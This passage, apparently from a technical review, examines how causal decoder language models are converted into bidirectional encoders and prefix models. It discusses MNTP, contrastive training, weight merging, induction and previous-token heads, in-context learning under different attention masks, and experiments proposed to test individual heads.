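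Masked language modelling and MNTP both do this by putting a placeholder where the token was. With *H* for the set of hidden positions and $\tilde x$ for the text with placeholders, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in H} \log p_i(x_i \mid \tilde x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MNTP}} = -\sum_{i \in H} \log p_{i-1}(x_i \mid \tilde x)$$

The subscript on *p* is the position whose output makes the prediction.

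For LLM2Vec, BehnamGhader and colleagues trained each unmasked decoder with MNTP for 1,000 steps, using 32 texts from Wikipedia per step. They used the underscore as the placeholder because these decoders have no special token for hidden text. They assumed that the models had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining, so this stage would teach them little except how to attend to later tokens. Instead of changing all the weights, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

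$$W' = W + BA$$

For the larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this stage took 100 minutes on one graphics processor. BehnamGhader and colleagues then merged the update into the weights and trained a new one contrastively for another 1,000 steps. In its general form, the contrastive loss for a text with embedding *h* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^-)/\tau}}$$

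Here $h^+$ is the embedding of the matching text, each $h^-$ is the embedding of a non-matching text, sim is cosine similarity, and *τ* controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

The table gives average scores on the 56 datasets of the MTEB embedding benchmark.

| Model | Original, causal | Unmasked, after MNTP | After MNTP and contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.05 | 41.43 | 49.42 |
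| Llama-2-7B | 44.54 | 45.70 | 55.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 49.43 | 56.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 48.84 | 56.23 |

Removing the causal mask had lowered Llama-3's score to 30.56. MNTP recovered all of that loss and added almost 5 points. After MNTP, Llama-2 scored only 1.2 points above its causal original. Contrastive training then added 7 to 10 points to every model. MNTP also improved every model's accuracy on every task that labels individual words, but contrastive training then lowered it. The two stages evidently change the hidden states in different ways, so a study of attention heads needs a saved copy of the model from each stage.

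Hidden states also provide evidence that MNTP teaches a model to use later text. In the test with sentences that share a beginning, Sheared-LLaMA's hidden states for the shared beginning alone clearly separated similar endings from different ones after MNTP.

A converted model's high embedding score is weaker evidence that its heads have learned to attend to later tokens, because a decoder can become a good text encoder with its causal mask still in place. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained causal and converted versions of the four models on the same labeled text pairs. The causal versions scored between 60.4 and 63.9, and the versions with bidirectional attention and MNTP scored only 1.1 to 1.6 points higher.

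### Where an induction head would have to work

MNTP and masked language modelling require different behaviour from an induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and later has "Maria" followed by a placeholder for "Lopez". Under MNTP, the model predicts the hidden token from the position of the second "Maria", so an induction head there can attend to the earlier "Lopez", as it did in the original decoder.

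Under masked language modelling, the model makes its prediction at the placeholder, one step to the right of "Maria". The placeholder contains no trace of "Maria", so the old query doesn't work there. A previous-token head could copy "Maria" into the placeholder's hidden state, and the induction head could learn to base its query on that copied information. Or the induction head could keep working at "Maria", and a previous-token head in a later layer could copy its result to the placeholder. Either solution needs heads to work together in a way the original decoder didn't require.

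This is an inference from how induction heads work, and it still needs a head-level test. It also applies less often as more tokens are hidden. If each token is hidden independently with 40% probability, the predicting position is itself a placeholder in 40% of MNTP predictions, and there too the induction head lacks the token it would use as its query.

MNTP can also reward an induction head for attending to later tokens. If "Maria Lopez" appears again after the placeholder, attending to that later "Lopez" would help as much as attending to an earlier one. A head could keep its query position and still start to use copies on both sides.

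### BidirLM: five variants of two decoders

Boizard and colleagues compared the steps of the recipe on Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B. They tested five variants, which were the original causal model, the same model with bidirectional attention switched on, and three bidirectional models trained further with MNTP, contrastive training, or MNTP followed by contrastive training. The MNTP stage used 10 billion tokens of English educational web pages, and the contrastive stage used 3 million samples. This part of the study compares the variants only by their task scores.

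When the mask was removed only for fine-tuning on each task, Gemma and Qwen improved at search and at labeling individual tokens but got worse at XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and at Seahorse, a test of rating summaries. With MNTP first, both models improved on all the tasks. Gemma gained 0.8 points on XNLI and 9.0 on Seahorse, and Qwen gained 2.7 and 8.4. Contrastive training alone beat MNTP alone by more than 13 points on the embedding benchmark but did worse on tasks such as XNLI and Seahorse. Using both stages matched or beat either one across the tasks.

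Some of these comparisons change both the mask and how the model's output is read. For tasks that need one vector per text, Boizard and colleagues took the last token's hidden state from causal models and the average over all tokens from bidirectional ones. Token labeling doesn't require combining a text into one vector, so it compares the masks more cleanly.

They also compared MNTP with masked language modelling, hiding 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the tokens. MNTP had the higher average score at every rate, although masked language modelling did better on Seahorse for Gemma at 20% and 30%. Samuel and Charpentier's proof that the two objectives are equally expressive suggests that the gap comes from the decoder's starting point rather than a limit on what masked language modelling can learn. Induction heads that keep their query position may contribute to MNTP's advantage, but they are unlikely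 to explain all of it, because MNTP worked best at 30% for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, and high rates often hide the token that the induction head would use as its query. A broader explanation is that the whole decoder, including its output layer, already uses each position to predict the next token.

Masked language modelling can still be part of a successful conversion. *DMRetriever* used it and got good search results, but those results don't show how MNTP would have done in its place.

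Longer training caused forgetting. After 30 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, Gemma had lost 7.0 points on Arabic search and Qwen 2.0 on code search. Boizard and colleagues countered this by averaging the converted weights with the causal original's:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\, W_{\text{original}} + (1-\lambda)\, W_{\text{converted}}$$

Of the values of *λ* tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, those near 0.5 worked best. Merging raised Gemma's scores by about 6 points on Arabic sentence inference and on code, and Qwen's by about 4 on mathematics. Replacing 20% to 30% of the English training text with other languages, mathematics and code also reduced forgetting, and combining this with merging worked best.

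### What similar weights imply about heads

Merging worked partly because the converted models had stayed close to their originals. Boizard and colleagues combined each layer's attention and feed-forward weights into one vector and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors from before and after conversion. The average was 0.97 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.78 for Gemma3-270M. Attention weights changed slightly less than feed-forward weights. Some heads could still have changed a lot, so these figures don't establish that conversion mostly reuses the original heads.

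If a vector's length stays the same, a cosine similarity of *c* means that the vector changed by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times its length. That factor is 0.24 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma, so even Qwen's weights changed by about a quarter of their size.

An average over whole layers can't show where those changes are, either. If about 13 of Qwen3-0.6B's 448 attention heads had new weights at right angles to the old ones, and the rest stayed the same, the average similarity of the attention weights would also be about 0.97. Thirteen heads would be enough to add several next-token heads and a few that match later copies.

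A head can also reverse its direction with little change in its weights. With rotary position encoding, rotating every query by the angle for two positions shifts all the head's scores two steps to the right:

$$(R_2\, q_i) \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i-2}\, k_j)$$

A head that peaked at the previous token, at offset −1, would then peak at the next token, at +1. Training can achieve this by rotating the head's query weights. For a pair of dimensions with an angle of *θ* per step, the old and new query weights have a cosine similarity of cos 2*θ*, and most pairs have very small angles. In a simplified head with Qwen3's rotary settings (128 dimensions and a base of one million) and equally large weights in every pair, the similarity of the query weights is about 0.93. The key, value and output weights stay the same, so the similarity for the whole head is about 0.98. This is higher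 than Qwen's average of 0.97, even though the head now attends to the next token instead of the previous one. A real previous-token head would probably rely more on pairs with large angles, which would lower the similarity.

Low-rank updates don't rule out such a reversal. If a positional head uses nearly the same query for every token, a rank-one update is enough to rotate that query. A head's weights can also change a lot while its function stays the same. For example, multiplying its value weights by an invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. Gemma's lower similarity is therefore weak evidence that its heads lost their roles.

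The success of merging is better evidence of reuse. If two heads had swapped roles during conversion, averaging would mix two unrelated functions in each. It would also spoil the reversed head in the example. For each pair of dimensions, the average of the old and new queries is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q + R_2\, q\right) = \cos\theta \; R_1\, q$$

This puts the peak at offset 0, so the merged head would attend mainly to the query token itself and do neither job. If many important heads had reversed this way, merging at 50% should have seriously damaged the merged model.

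However, Boizard and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for each task after merging, which could have repaired some of the damage. In another experiment, they merged the converted Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3Guard, a causal model specialized in detecting unsafe content. The merged model reached more than 93% of its best score after 20 fine-tuning steps on 80 examples, which left less time for repair. So weights learned under a causal mask can be useful in a bidirectional model almost immediately. This makes wholesale reorganization of the heads unlikely, but we can't tell from a task score which heads kept their roles.

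### Removing the mask only for fine-tuning

Some engineers skip the intermediate training and remove the mask when they fine-tune the model for a particular task. Two studies disagree about whether this works. In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) trained 24 models from scratch on the same data, for 100 billion tokens each, varying the mask and the objective. They then fine-tuned the models on six language-understanding tasks with either causal or bidirectional attention. The table gives the average accuracy for models pretrained with causal attention.

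| Pretraining objective | Parameters | Fine-tuned with causal attention | Fine-tuned with bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 125 million | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Next-token prediction | 355 million | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Next-token prediction | 6.7 billion | 88.6 | 80.3 |
| Next-token prediction and restoring hidden tokens | 125 million | 83.5 | 80.8 |
| Next-token prediction and restoring hidden tokens | 355 million | 85.9 | 82.5 |
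| Next-token prediction and restoring hidden tokens | 6.7 billion | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| Restoring hidden tokens only | 125 million | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Restoring hidden tokens only | 355 million | 85.2 | 85.1 |

Ordinary decoders lost 7.7 to 9.5 points across the five sizes tested. That is a large loss given that the classifier read a special token at the end of the text, and this token can attend to every other token under either mask. Models trained only to restore hidden tokens lost almost nothing, even though they also had a causal mask throughout pretraining.

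The reason may be that Artetxe and colleagues moved the placeholders for hidden tokens to the end of the text but kept their original position embeddings. A placeholder for the fifth token therefore came after the sixth, seventh and later tokens and could attend to them without breaking the causal mask. This trained the heads to attend to tokens with later positions, which ordinary decoders are never trained to do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on both objectives had nearly as much of this training and still lost 2.7 to 4.1 points. Next-token prediction may create heads that later tokens easily disrupt, though these scores can't show whether it does.

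Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 decoders with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the GLUE language-understanding tasks, using bidirectional attention and no intermediate training, and called the resulting model Gemma Encoder. The smaller model averaged 89.4, compared with 88.6 for the best causal setup, and the larger model averaged 90.9, compared with 90.4 for the best causal setup.

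The size of the gain depends on how the token outputs are pooled. Averaging them puts a causal model at a disadvantage because its early tokens can attend to little of the text.

| Model | How the text vector is formed | Causal | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Average of all tokens | 84.5 | 89.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Last token | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Average of all tokens | 87.5 | 89.7 |
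| Gemma-2 9B | Last token | 90.4 | 90.9 |

With the last token, which is closest to Artetxe and colleagues' setup, removing the mask added only 0.5 points. Most of that gain came from two small datasets. On one of them, RTE, the larger model gained 2.5 points, or about seven of the 277 test examples. Suganthan and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across repeated runs. Their results are good evidence that removing the mask did no harm, but much weaker evidence that it helped when the last token was used. Even without a clear gain, this result is very different from a loss of 8 points.

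Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because Artetxe and colleagues' largest model falls between the two Gemma models in size and lost 8.3 points. The amount of pretraining is a more plausible cause. Gemma-2's developers pretrained it on trillions of tokens, many times the 100 billion in the earlier study. But Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B, pretrained on 6 and 36 trillion tokens, still had mixed results without intermediate training. Fine-tuning settings may matter too. Suganthan and colleagues randomly switched off 10% of certain activations during fine-tuning, and without this the bidirectional models scored 2.2 and 1.3 points lower. Both drops exceed the effect of the mask on the last token.

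Intermediate training doesn't explain the disagreement either, since neither Gemma-2 nor the ordinary decoders in the earlier study had any. But it does seem to be the most reliable remedy. In Artetxe and colleagues' study, the change of mask did little harm to models that had learned to restore hidden tokens, and in BidirLM, MNTP turned mixed results into gains. A researcher could test the role of pretraining by fine-tuning the same decoder with and without the causal mask, under identical settings, from copies saved after 100 billion, 1 trillion and more tokens.

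### Unmasking only some layers

Fine-tuned decoders can also mix causal and bidirectional layers. BehnamGhader and colleagues describe two examples. In *Looking Right Is Sometimes Right* (2024), Dukić and Šnajder removed the mask from a group of layers while fine-tuning decoders to recognize names and phrases. In *BeLLM* (2024), Li and Li made only the last layer bidirectional while training a model contrastively to compare sentences.

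These designs are useful for studying heads because part of the model stays causal. Below the lowest unmasked layer, every head still has a causal mask and receives no information about later tokens, so if a head there changes its role, the cause must be the new training.

When only the last layer is bidirectional, its heads can attend to later tokens, but those tokens' hidden states still come from causal layers. The last token gains nothing, as in the first layer of a fully unmasked decoder, because no tokens follow it. For any given set of weights, an embedding taken from the last token is therefore the same with or without the mask in that layer. Any benefit has to come through other tokens, for example by averaging over all tokens.

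### Encoders and decoders trained in pairs

Paired suites such as Ettin contain encoders and decoders that share their design and training data. Researchers can use them to compare how many heads of each kind develop under the two ways of training. However, the two models in a pair usually differ in both mask and objective, and their heads can't be matched one to one.

Two of Artetxe and colleagues' models come closer to isolating the effect of the mask. Both were trained only to restore hidden tokens, one with causal attention and one with bidirectional attention. When each model kept its mask during fine-tuning, the bidirectional model scored 84.4 against 82.7 at 125 million parameters and 88.0 against 85.2 at 355 million. The bidirectional models were also 1.4 and 1.6 points better at restoring a single hidden word. Placeholders could attend to text on both sides in both models, so the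 difference comes mainly from the visible tokens, whose hidden states included information from later text only in the bidirectional model. Comparing the numbers of previous-token, next-token and induction heads in such a pair would be more informative than comparing an ordinary decoder with BERT.

### Decoders converted into diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are meant to generate text, so their developers usually leave out the contrastive stage. *From AR to Diffusion* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) credits DiffuLLaMA with pioneering the conversion of decoders by relaxing the causal mask. One way to relax the mask is to open a growing share of the links to later tokens during training. Researchers can then save the model at several points and track each head as the mask opens. A previous-token head that keeps its attention peak at every point has kept its role, while one that loses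 the peak halfway and regains it later may have been rebuilt.

Kong, Lee and Jo's study of DiffuLLaMA and Dream provides the closest thing to head-level evidence on conversion. It found that the most important heads and feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5 and in Dream overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. This fits poorly with the idea that conversion leaves most roles in place. However, the study measured importance, and a head can become less important for a task while keeping its attention pattern. BidirLM's weight comparisons and the diffusion results also concern different models with different training, so they don't directly contradict each other.

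Ma and colleagues kept the causal mask in their conversion, FLUID. They trained a 7-billion-parameter decoder to restore hidden tokens using only earlier text, with low-rank updates and an added next-token loss for the visible text. FLUID shows that the training objective can change without removing the mask. A model trained this way, with the same starting decoder and data as a bidirectional conversion, would provide the control that most conversion studies lack.

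### A before-and-after test for individual heads

To find out what conversion does to a head, a researcher needs to separate three outcomes. A reused head keeps its old role. A redirected head attends to new targets but processes what it finds there in the same way as before. A newly formed head has a role that the original head didn't have in any form. The test has five steps:

1. Take the original decoder, the converted model after MNTP, and the converted model after contrastive training. Train a control with MNTP on the same texts in the same order, but with the causal mask in place.
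2. Run the original with and without its mask, the converted models without it, and the control with it. Use identical tokens throughout, both in ordinary text and in repeated random sequences.
3. Give every head its scores for the previous token, the next token, earlier copies and later copies, with the corrections described earlier. For a model trained with masked language modelling, move the induction targets by one position.
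4. Disable each candidate head and measure the loss on hidden tokens in the converted models and the control, and next-token loss in the causal original.
5. Put the head's original weights back into the converted model and measure the loss on hidden tokens again.

The table shows attention scores for four invented heads. Each cell gives the share of attention on the previous token, then the share on the next.

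| Original, causal | Original, unmasked | Converted, unmasked | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0 | 0.62, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.04 | Reused |
| 0.85, 0 | 0.62, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.72 | Redirected |
| 0.03, 0 | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.70 | Newly formed |
| 0.03, 0 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.03, 0.60 | Preference already there, blocked by the mask |

The weights of the head in the last row already favored the next token before retraining, perhaps by accident, and retraining hardly changed them. Without the unmasked run of the original model, the head would seem to have formed during retraining. If disabling the head harms the converted model but not the unmasked original, the rest of the model learned to use its attention during retraining.

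Restoring a head's original weights tests these labels. If the head in the first row is important and reused, disabling it should raise the loss, while restoring its old weights should make little difference. For the redirected head, restoring the old query and key weights should raise the loss, because they determine where the head attends. Restoring only the old value and output weights should have little effect. If this raises the loss as much as disabling the head does, the head has changed both where it attends and what it passes on, and "newly formed" is the better label. In many recent decoders, several heads share key and value weights. In Qwen3-0.6B, each pair of heads shares them, so the researcher has to restore those weights for both heads together.

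If a previous-token head weakens by the same amount in the causal control, the new objective or the new text is enough to explain the weakening. A control that continues next-token prediction would be easier to train, but it would not separate the effect of changing the objective from the effect of removing the mask.

Gemma3-270M is a practical place to start because it has only 72 heads, and Boizard and colleagues have released their checkpoints and experimental variants. None of their five variants is the causal MNTP control, so the researcher would have to train it. Most of Gemma3's layers limit attention to a window of 512 tokens, so test texts should be shorter than that to avoid confusing the window's effect with the mask's.

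At a false-positive rate of 1%, four or five of Qwen3-0.6B's 448 heads would pass the threshold by chance, so the researcher should pick candidates on one set of texts and confirm them on another. Repeating the conversion with the training texts in a different order would also help. If the same heads come to attend to the next token each time, something in the original weights probably predisposes them to do so. If different heads do it in each run, the role is a product of retraining, and a head's label from one converted model won't carry over to another, even when both started from the same decoder.

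## Prefix language models, where one set of weights works under two masks

Retraining a decoder as an encoder changes its weights, and removing the mask without retraining exposes its heads to distances that were absent from training. A prefix language model avoids both problems because it trains the same weights under both masks. Studies of these models have mostly reported task scores, prediction loss and the results of classifiers trained on hidden states. Of the studies cited here, only Gu and colleagues' examines individual heads, by counting attention sinks in a small prefix model.

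### From UniLM to UL2

If the prefix is *P* tokens long, the token at position *i* may attend to the token at position *j* whenever

$$j \le \max(i, P)$$

During training, the loss covers only the tokens after the prefix. At inference, the prompt is the prefix, and the model processes it once before generating the continuation token by token. The prefix's hidden states stay fixed during generation because no prefix token can attend to the continuation.

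UniLM (2019) was an early model of this kind. *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a single transformer trained on left-to-right, bidirectional and sequence-to-sequence language modelling, and compares the last of these to prefix language modelling. Like BERT, UniLM replaces some tokens with placeholders and predicts each hidden token at its own position, so a prefix-matching test on it would need the shifted targets described earlier.

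UL2 trains a model on a mixture of tasks that remove part of a text and have the model restore it. Tay and colleagues define each task by the average length of the removed spans, the fraction of the text removed and the number of spans. For a text of 512 tokens, one span of 512 tokens gives ordinary next-token prediction. One span of 384 tokens that reaches the end of the text gives prefix language modelling with a prefix of 128. The mixture has three parts:

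- R-denoising (regular) is the span corruption used to train T5.
- S-denoising (sequential) keeps the beginning of the text and removes the rest, so it is prefix language modelling.
- X-denoising (extreme) removes very long spans or a very large share of the text.

A single stack that learns all three tasks can use the same mask for each, with bidirectional attention over the input and causal attention over the removed text. The tasks differ in what the input contains. In R-denoising, the model reads the text on both sides of a gap before restoring it. A head can then attend to words that followed the gap in the original document but come before the restored text in the sequence the model processes. If future attention share is computed from sequence order, this counts as attention to the past.

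Tay and colleagues also give each kind of task its own mode token, which they add to the input during pretraining. A user can later add the same token to select that mode.

The name UL2 refers to both a training method and a model. The method works with a single stack or an encoder-decoder, but *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) confirms that the final 20-billion-parameter model is an encoder-decoder, so it can't be used to compare one head under two masks. The same paper introduces U-PaLM, a version of the PaLM decoder trained further on UL2's tasks. U-PaLM keeps PaLM's single stack, so it is better suited to this comparison.

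Tay and colleagues found that the choice of training task affected performance much more than the choice between a single stack and an encoder-decoder. Although this finding is about task scores, it is a reason not to attribute every difference between a UL2-trained model and an ordinary decoder to the mask.

### The same passage in the prefix and in the continuation

It is better to compare the masks in two separate runs that use the same text and differ only in where the prefix ends. If a single run had a passage in the prefix and repeated it in the continuation, the second copy would be at later positions, with more text before it, and induction heads could attend from it to the first copy.

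Suppose a text has 300 tokens and the passage of interest runs from token 101 to token 200. The passage has bidirectional attention if the prefix ends at token 200, and causal attention if it ends at token 100. Every token keeps the same position in both runs. In the first layer, each head also computes the same scores, so the check described earlier should return the causal weights exactly.

The number of visible tokens still differs. A query at position 150 can attend to 200 tokens in the first run and 150 in the second. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore has a future attention share of 25% in the first run and zero in the second, and its weight on the previous token rises from 0.50% to 0.67%. Each score needs a separate baseline for each run.

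Moving the boundary also affects tokens 1 to 100. When the prefix ends at 200, these tokens can attend to the passage, which changes the hidden states that heads in the passage receive from them. A third run can separate the two effects by letting tokens 1 to 100 attend only to one another, while the passage attends to itself in both directions and to everything before it. The difference between this run and the causal one comes from the new links within the passage. The model was not trained with this mask, so the result is a diagnostic and not a measure of normal behavior.

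If the researcher uses the R-denoising token in one run and the S-denoising token in the other, a difference in a head's score may come from the token rather than the mask. Running each boundary with each token, four runs in all, separates the two effects. If the score changes with the boundary under both tokens, the mask is responsible. The researcher should also compute a separate sink score for the mode token, because the sink in a prefix model can be at any prefix token.

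The training objective limits what these scores can show. Prefix language modelling has no loss at positions within the prefix, except at the last prefix token, where the model predicts the first token of the continuation. If the score of an induction head that is active in the continuation falls in the prefix, the mask has changed the head's attention, but the head may have learned this response because there was little or nothing to predict there during training.

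The final layer should be left out. No later layer uses its output at prefix positions, and the last prefix token has no later prefix tokens to attend to. Attention to later tokens in this layer therefore never affects the loss, so training never shapes it directly.

Artetxe and colleagues ran a similar test, but measured prediction loss instead of head scores. They gave their prefix language models the first 80% of each document and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on the rest. Making the whole first part bidirectional rather than causal lowered perplexity from 20.29 to 20.16 in a model with 125 million parameters, and from 16.05 to 15.88 in one with 355 million. Making only part of it bidirectional gave perplexities in between.

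These gains are about 1% or less, so the models work almost equally well under either mask. Their fine-tuning scores were also similar. The smaller model scored 84.2 with causal attention and 83.5 with bidirectional attention, and the larger scored 85.8 and 86.2. Training with both masks evidently prevents the large loss seen in ordinary decoders in the same study, but stable scores don't mean that each head behaves the same way under both masks. Some heads could change their attention while others compensate, or a few heads could produce most of the small gain.

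Ordinary decoders still had slightly lower perplexity, at 19.99 and 15.67. Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to the prefix, which reduces the number of tokens that contribute to the training loss.

### Demonstrations that later ones can revise

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, without changing the weights. Consider the prompt "2 → 4, 3 → 9, 5 → ?". The first demonstration fits doubling, adding two or squaring, but of these only squaring also fits the second.

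Under a causal mask, the hidden states for "2 → 4" are the same whatever comes next, so they can't encode that the rule is squaring. The model may still output 25, because the final position can attend to both demonstrations, but it has to reconcile them at that position. With the demonstrations in a bidirectional prefix, the tokens of "2 → 4" can attend to "3 → 9" in the first layer. From the second layer on, the final position can read hidden states for "2 → 4" that already contain information from "3 → 9". The final position can attend to the same tokens under both masks, so the whole difference comes from the hidden states of those tokens.

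Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analyzed this difference mathematically. Their task is linear regression, in which each demonstration pairs an input vector *x* with a number *y*, and the model has to find weights *w* such that *w* · *x* predicts *y*. They removed the softmax from attention and used a fixed set of model weights under which each layer performs one step of gradient descent. With *n* demonstrations and a step size *η*, layer *l* of the prefix model computes

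$$w^{(l)} = w^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^{(l-1)}\cdot x_i\right)x_i$$

Every demonstration uses the same estimate of *w*, and all their errors contribute to the next estimate. With enough layers and a suitable step size, the estimate reaches the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error.

Under the causal mask, each demonstration has its own estimate, based only on itself and the ones before it:

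$$w_j^{(l)} = w_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\left(y_i - w_i^{(l-1)}\cdot x_i\right)x_i$$

After enough layers, these estimates settle into a chain:

$$w_{j+1}^{*} = w_j^{*} + \frac{y_{j+1} - w_j^{*}\cdot x_{j+1}}{\|x_{j+1}\|^2}\,x_{j+1}$$

Each new demonstration corrects the previous estimate just enough to fit itself exactly, even if that spoils the fit to earlier demonstrations.

An example with two demonstrations shows the problem. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1). Demonstration A has input (1, 0) and answer 1, and demonstration B has input (1, 1) and answer 2. The query is (0, 1), so the correct prediction is 1. The final estimate is a multiple of A's input plus a multiple of B's.

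| Mask and order | Multiple of A | Multiple of B | Final weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, either order | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Causal, A then B | 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Causal, B then A | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

When A comes first, the causal model fits A using (1, 0) alone and can't revise that contribution later. B then adds half of its own input, which fits B but raises the prediction for A from 1 to 1.5. In the prefix model, A's contribution first grows, then shrinks to zero as B's grows. The causal model gets the right answer if B comes first, so the causal mask makes the result depend on the order of the demonstrations.

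Ding and colleagues conclude that the causal model may not reach the best solution even with unlimited layers and demonstrations. Their proof applies to linear attention with these particular weights, which another group had designed for full attention, so it doesn't rule out a causal model with different weights doing better. In their simulations with inputs centered on zero, the causal model did eventually approach the right answer, but it needed more than 100 demonstrations to bring the error below 0.01, and more still when the inputs were centered further from zero.

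They also trained ordinary 24-layer transformers with softmax attention, using a separate model for each mask and 40 demonstrations per prompt. When each layer had its own weights, the squared error on linear regression was 0.0025 with the prefix mask and 0.016 with the causal one. On a three-class classification task, the error rates were 27.6% and 32.1%, respectively. Shuffling the demonstrations during training brought the classification error rates to 26.1% and 26.2%, but the causal model's regression error was still about four times the prefix model's. Training can therefore remove part of the causal model's disadvantage, at least on some tasks.

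The large-model experiments also used separately trained weights for each mask. Ding and colleagues pretrained T5-style single-stack models from scratch on span corruption, then fine-tuned them on instructions. For PaLM2, which had already been pretrained on a mixture of objectives, they changed the mask only during fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with five demonstrations per prompt.

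| Model | Prefix mask | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| T5-style, Base | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| T5-style, Large | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| T5-style, XL | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| PaLM2 Gecko | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| PaLM2 Otter | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| PaLM2 Unicorn | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The two smallest causal models scored little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The T5-style causal models also represent ordinary decoders poorly, because they were trained on span corruption rather than on predicting every token. The PaLM2 results avoid both problems and show a steady gain of 3 to 4 points. Ding and colleagues do not claim that the prefix mask would help a model pretrained only with a causal mask, and the results from removing the mask without further training support that caution.

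Artetxe and colleagues measured how training with a prefix affects performance on zero-shot tasks, which have no demonstrations in the prompt. Their 355-million-parameter prefix model averaged 57.1 on six such tasks, compared with 57.7 for an ordinary decoder. They call bidirectional attention harmful for these tasks, which seems to contradict the results above, but they ran both models with a causal mask, so the test doesn't show the effect of using bidirectional attention at test time.

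*Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses the related problem of sensitivity to demonstration order. It argues that existing ways of removing this sensitivity sacrifice other useful properties to some degree, including the ability to predict every demonstration in the prompt, which gives the model more to learn from. Prefix training has the same drawback, since demonstrations inside the prefix don't contribute to the loss. This doesn't refute Ding and colleagues' argument about what the causal mask prevents.

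None of these experiments measures individual heads. The theory describes exactly how a demonstration's hidden state could change under a prefix mask, but real heads may not work this way.

### A prefix mask that training never used

Most of the mixed-objective models that Samuel and Charpentier trained gained more than one percentage point from using a prefix mask at test time, though they had never trained with one. The 50 models in the study have 470 million parameters each and learned from different mixtures of next-token prediction and MNTP. Under the prefix mask, they processed the context of each question bidirectionally and the possible answers causally. The gain is an average over nine tasks, with scores scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result 100.

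Each model used the same weights under both masks, so the gain comes from the mask alone. Causal positions in the answer can therefore use hidden states that bidirectional attention produced in the context. The models always had placeholders in their input when they trained with bidirectional attention, but this prompt contained none, so the models don't need placeholders in the context to use later text.

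The one-point gain does not show what each head contributes, because it could arise in any of three ways. Most heads might keep one role under both masks, with a few next-token heads providing the new information. Many heads might instead change their attention depending on whether later tokens are visible. Or the gain might be mostly indirect, with heads in the upper layers keeping their attention patterns but reading richer hidden states.

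Bidirectional training can be a very small part of the mixture. When training data was repeated no more than about 16 times, models that spent between 1/256 and 1/16 of their training on MNTP scored similarly in fully bidirectional tests, and all scored much better than models trained only on MNTP. Samuel and Charpentier suggest that models learn quickly from next-token prediction and need only a little MNTP to work bidirectionally. If so, most head roles may develop under the causal mask and then also be used under the bidirectional one, but testing this would require tracking heads during training.

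### Bidirectional attention among image patches

Models that process images and text often cut an image into patches and give each patch a token. In a causal model, the first patch can't attend to any other part of the image. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) let image tokens attend to one another in both directions and kept the causal mask for every other pair. A prefix mask, such as the one in the vision-language model PaliGemma, would also make attention bidirectional for the prompt's text.

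They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of each layer of the language model to test whether those states encode what each patch shows, such as a wall or the sky. Accuracy on the first patch rose from 0.62 with causal attention to 0.76 with bidirectional attention, on the second from 0.69 to 0.79, and on the third from 0.71 to 0.79. The difference shrank over later patches.

These figures come from two models with different weights. Wu and colleagues trained both from Vicuna-7B, a causal decoder, in the same two stages on the same data. They first trained only an adapter that connects the image encoder to the decoder, then also trained the decoder's weights. Each model used its own mask throughout, so the 14-point gain combines the direct effect of the new links with any effect of training the weights with those links.

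The classifier may also account for part of the gain. Each layer has one classifier for all 576 patches. In the causal model, the first few patches have much less context than the rest, so a classifier fitted mostly to later patches may classify them poorly even if their hidden states contain the information needed. Training a separate classifier for the first patch in each model would test this.

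Over whole images, the benefit depended on the image encoder. The best score across layers rose by 0.42 points with the CLIP encoder and 0.32 with DINOv2, but by 5.87 with SigLIP. Wu and colleagues conclude from the position results that a patch needs only a modest number of visible neighbors, so the causal mask mainly harms the earliest patches. The larger gain with SigLIP suggests this doesn't hold equally for every encoder.

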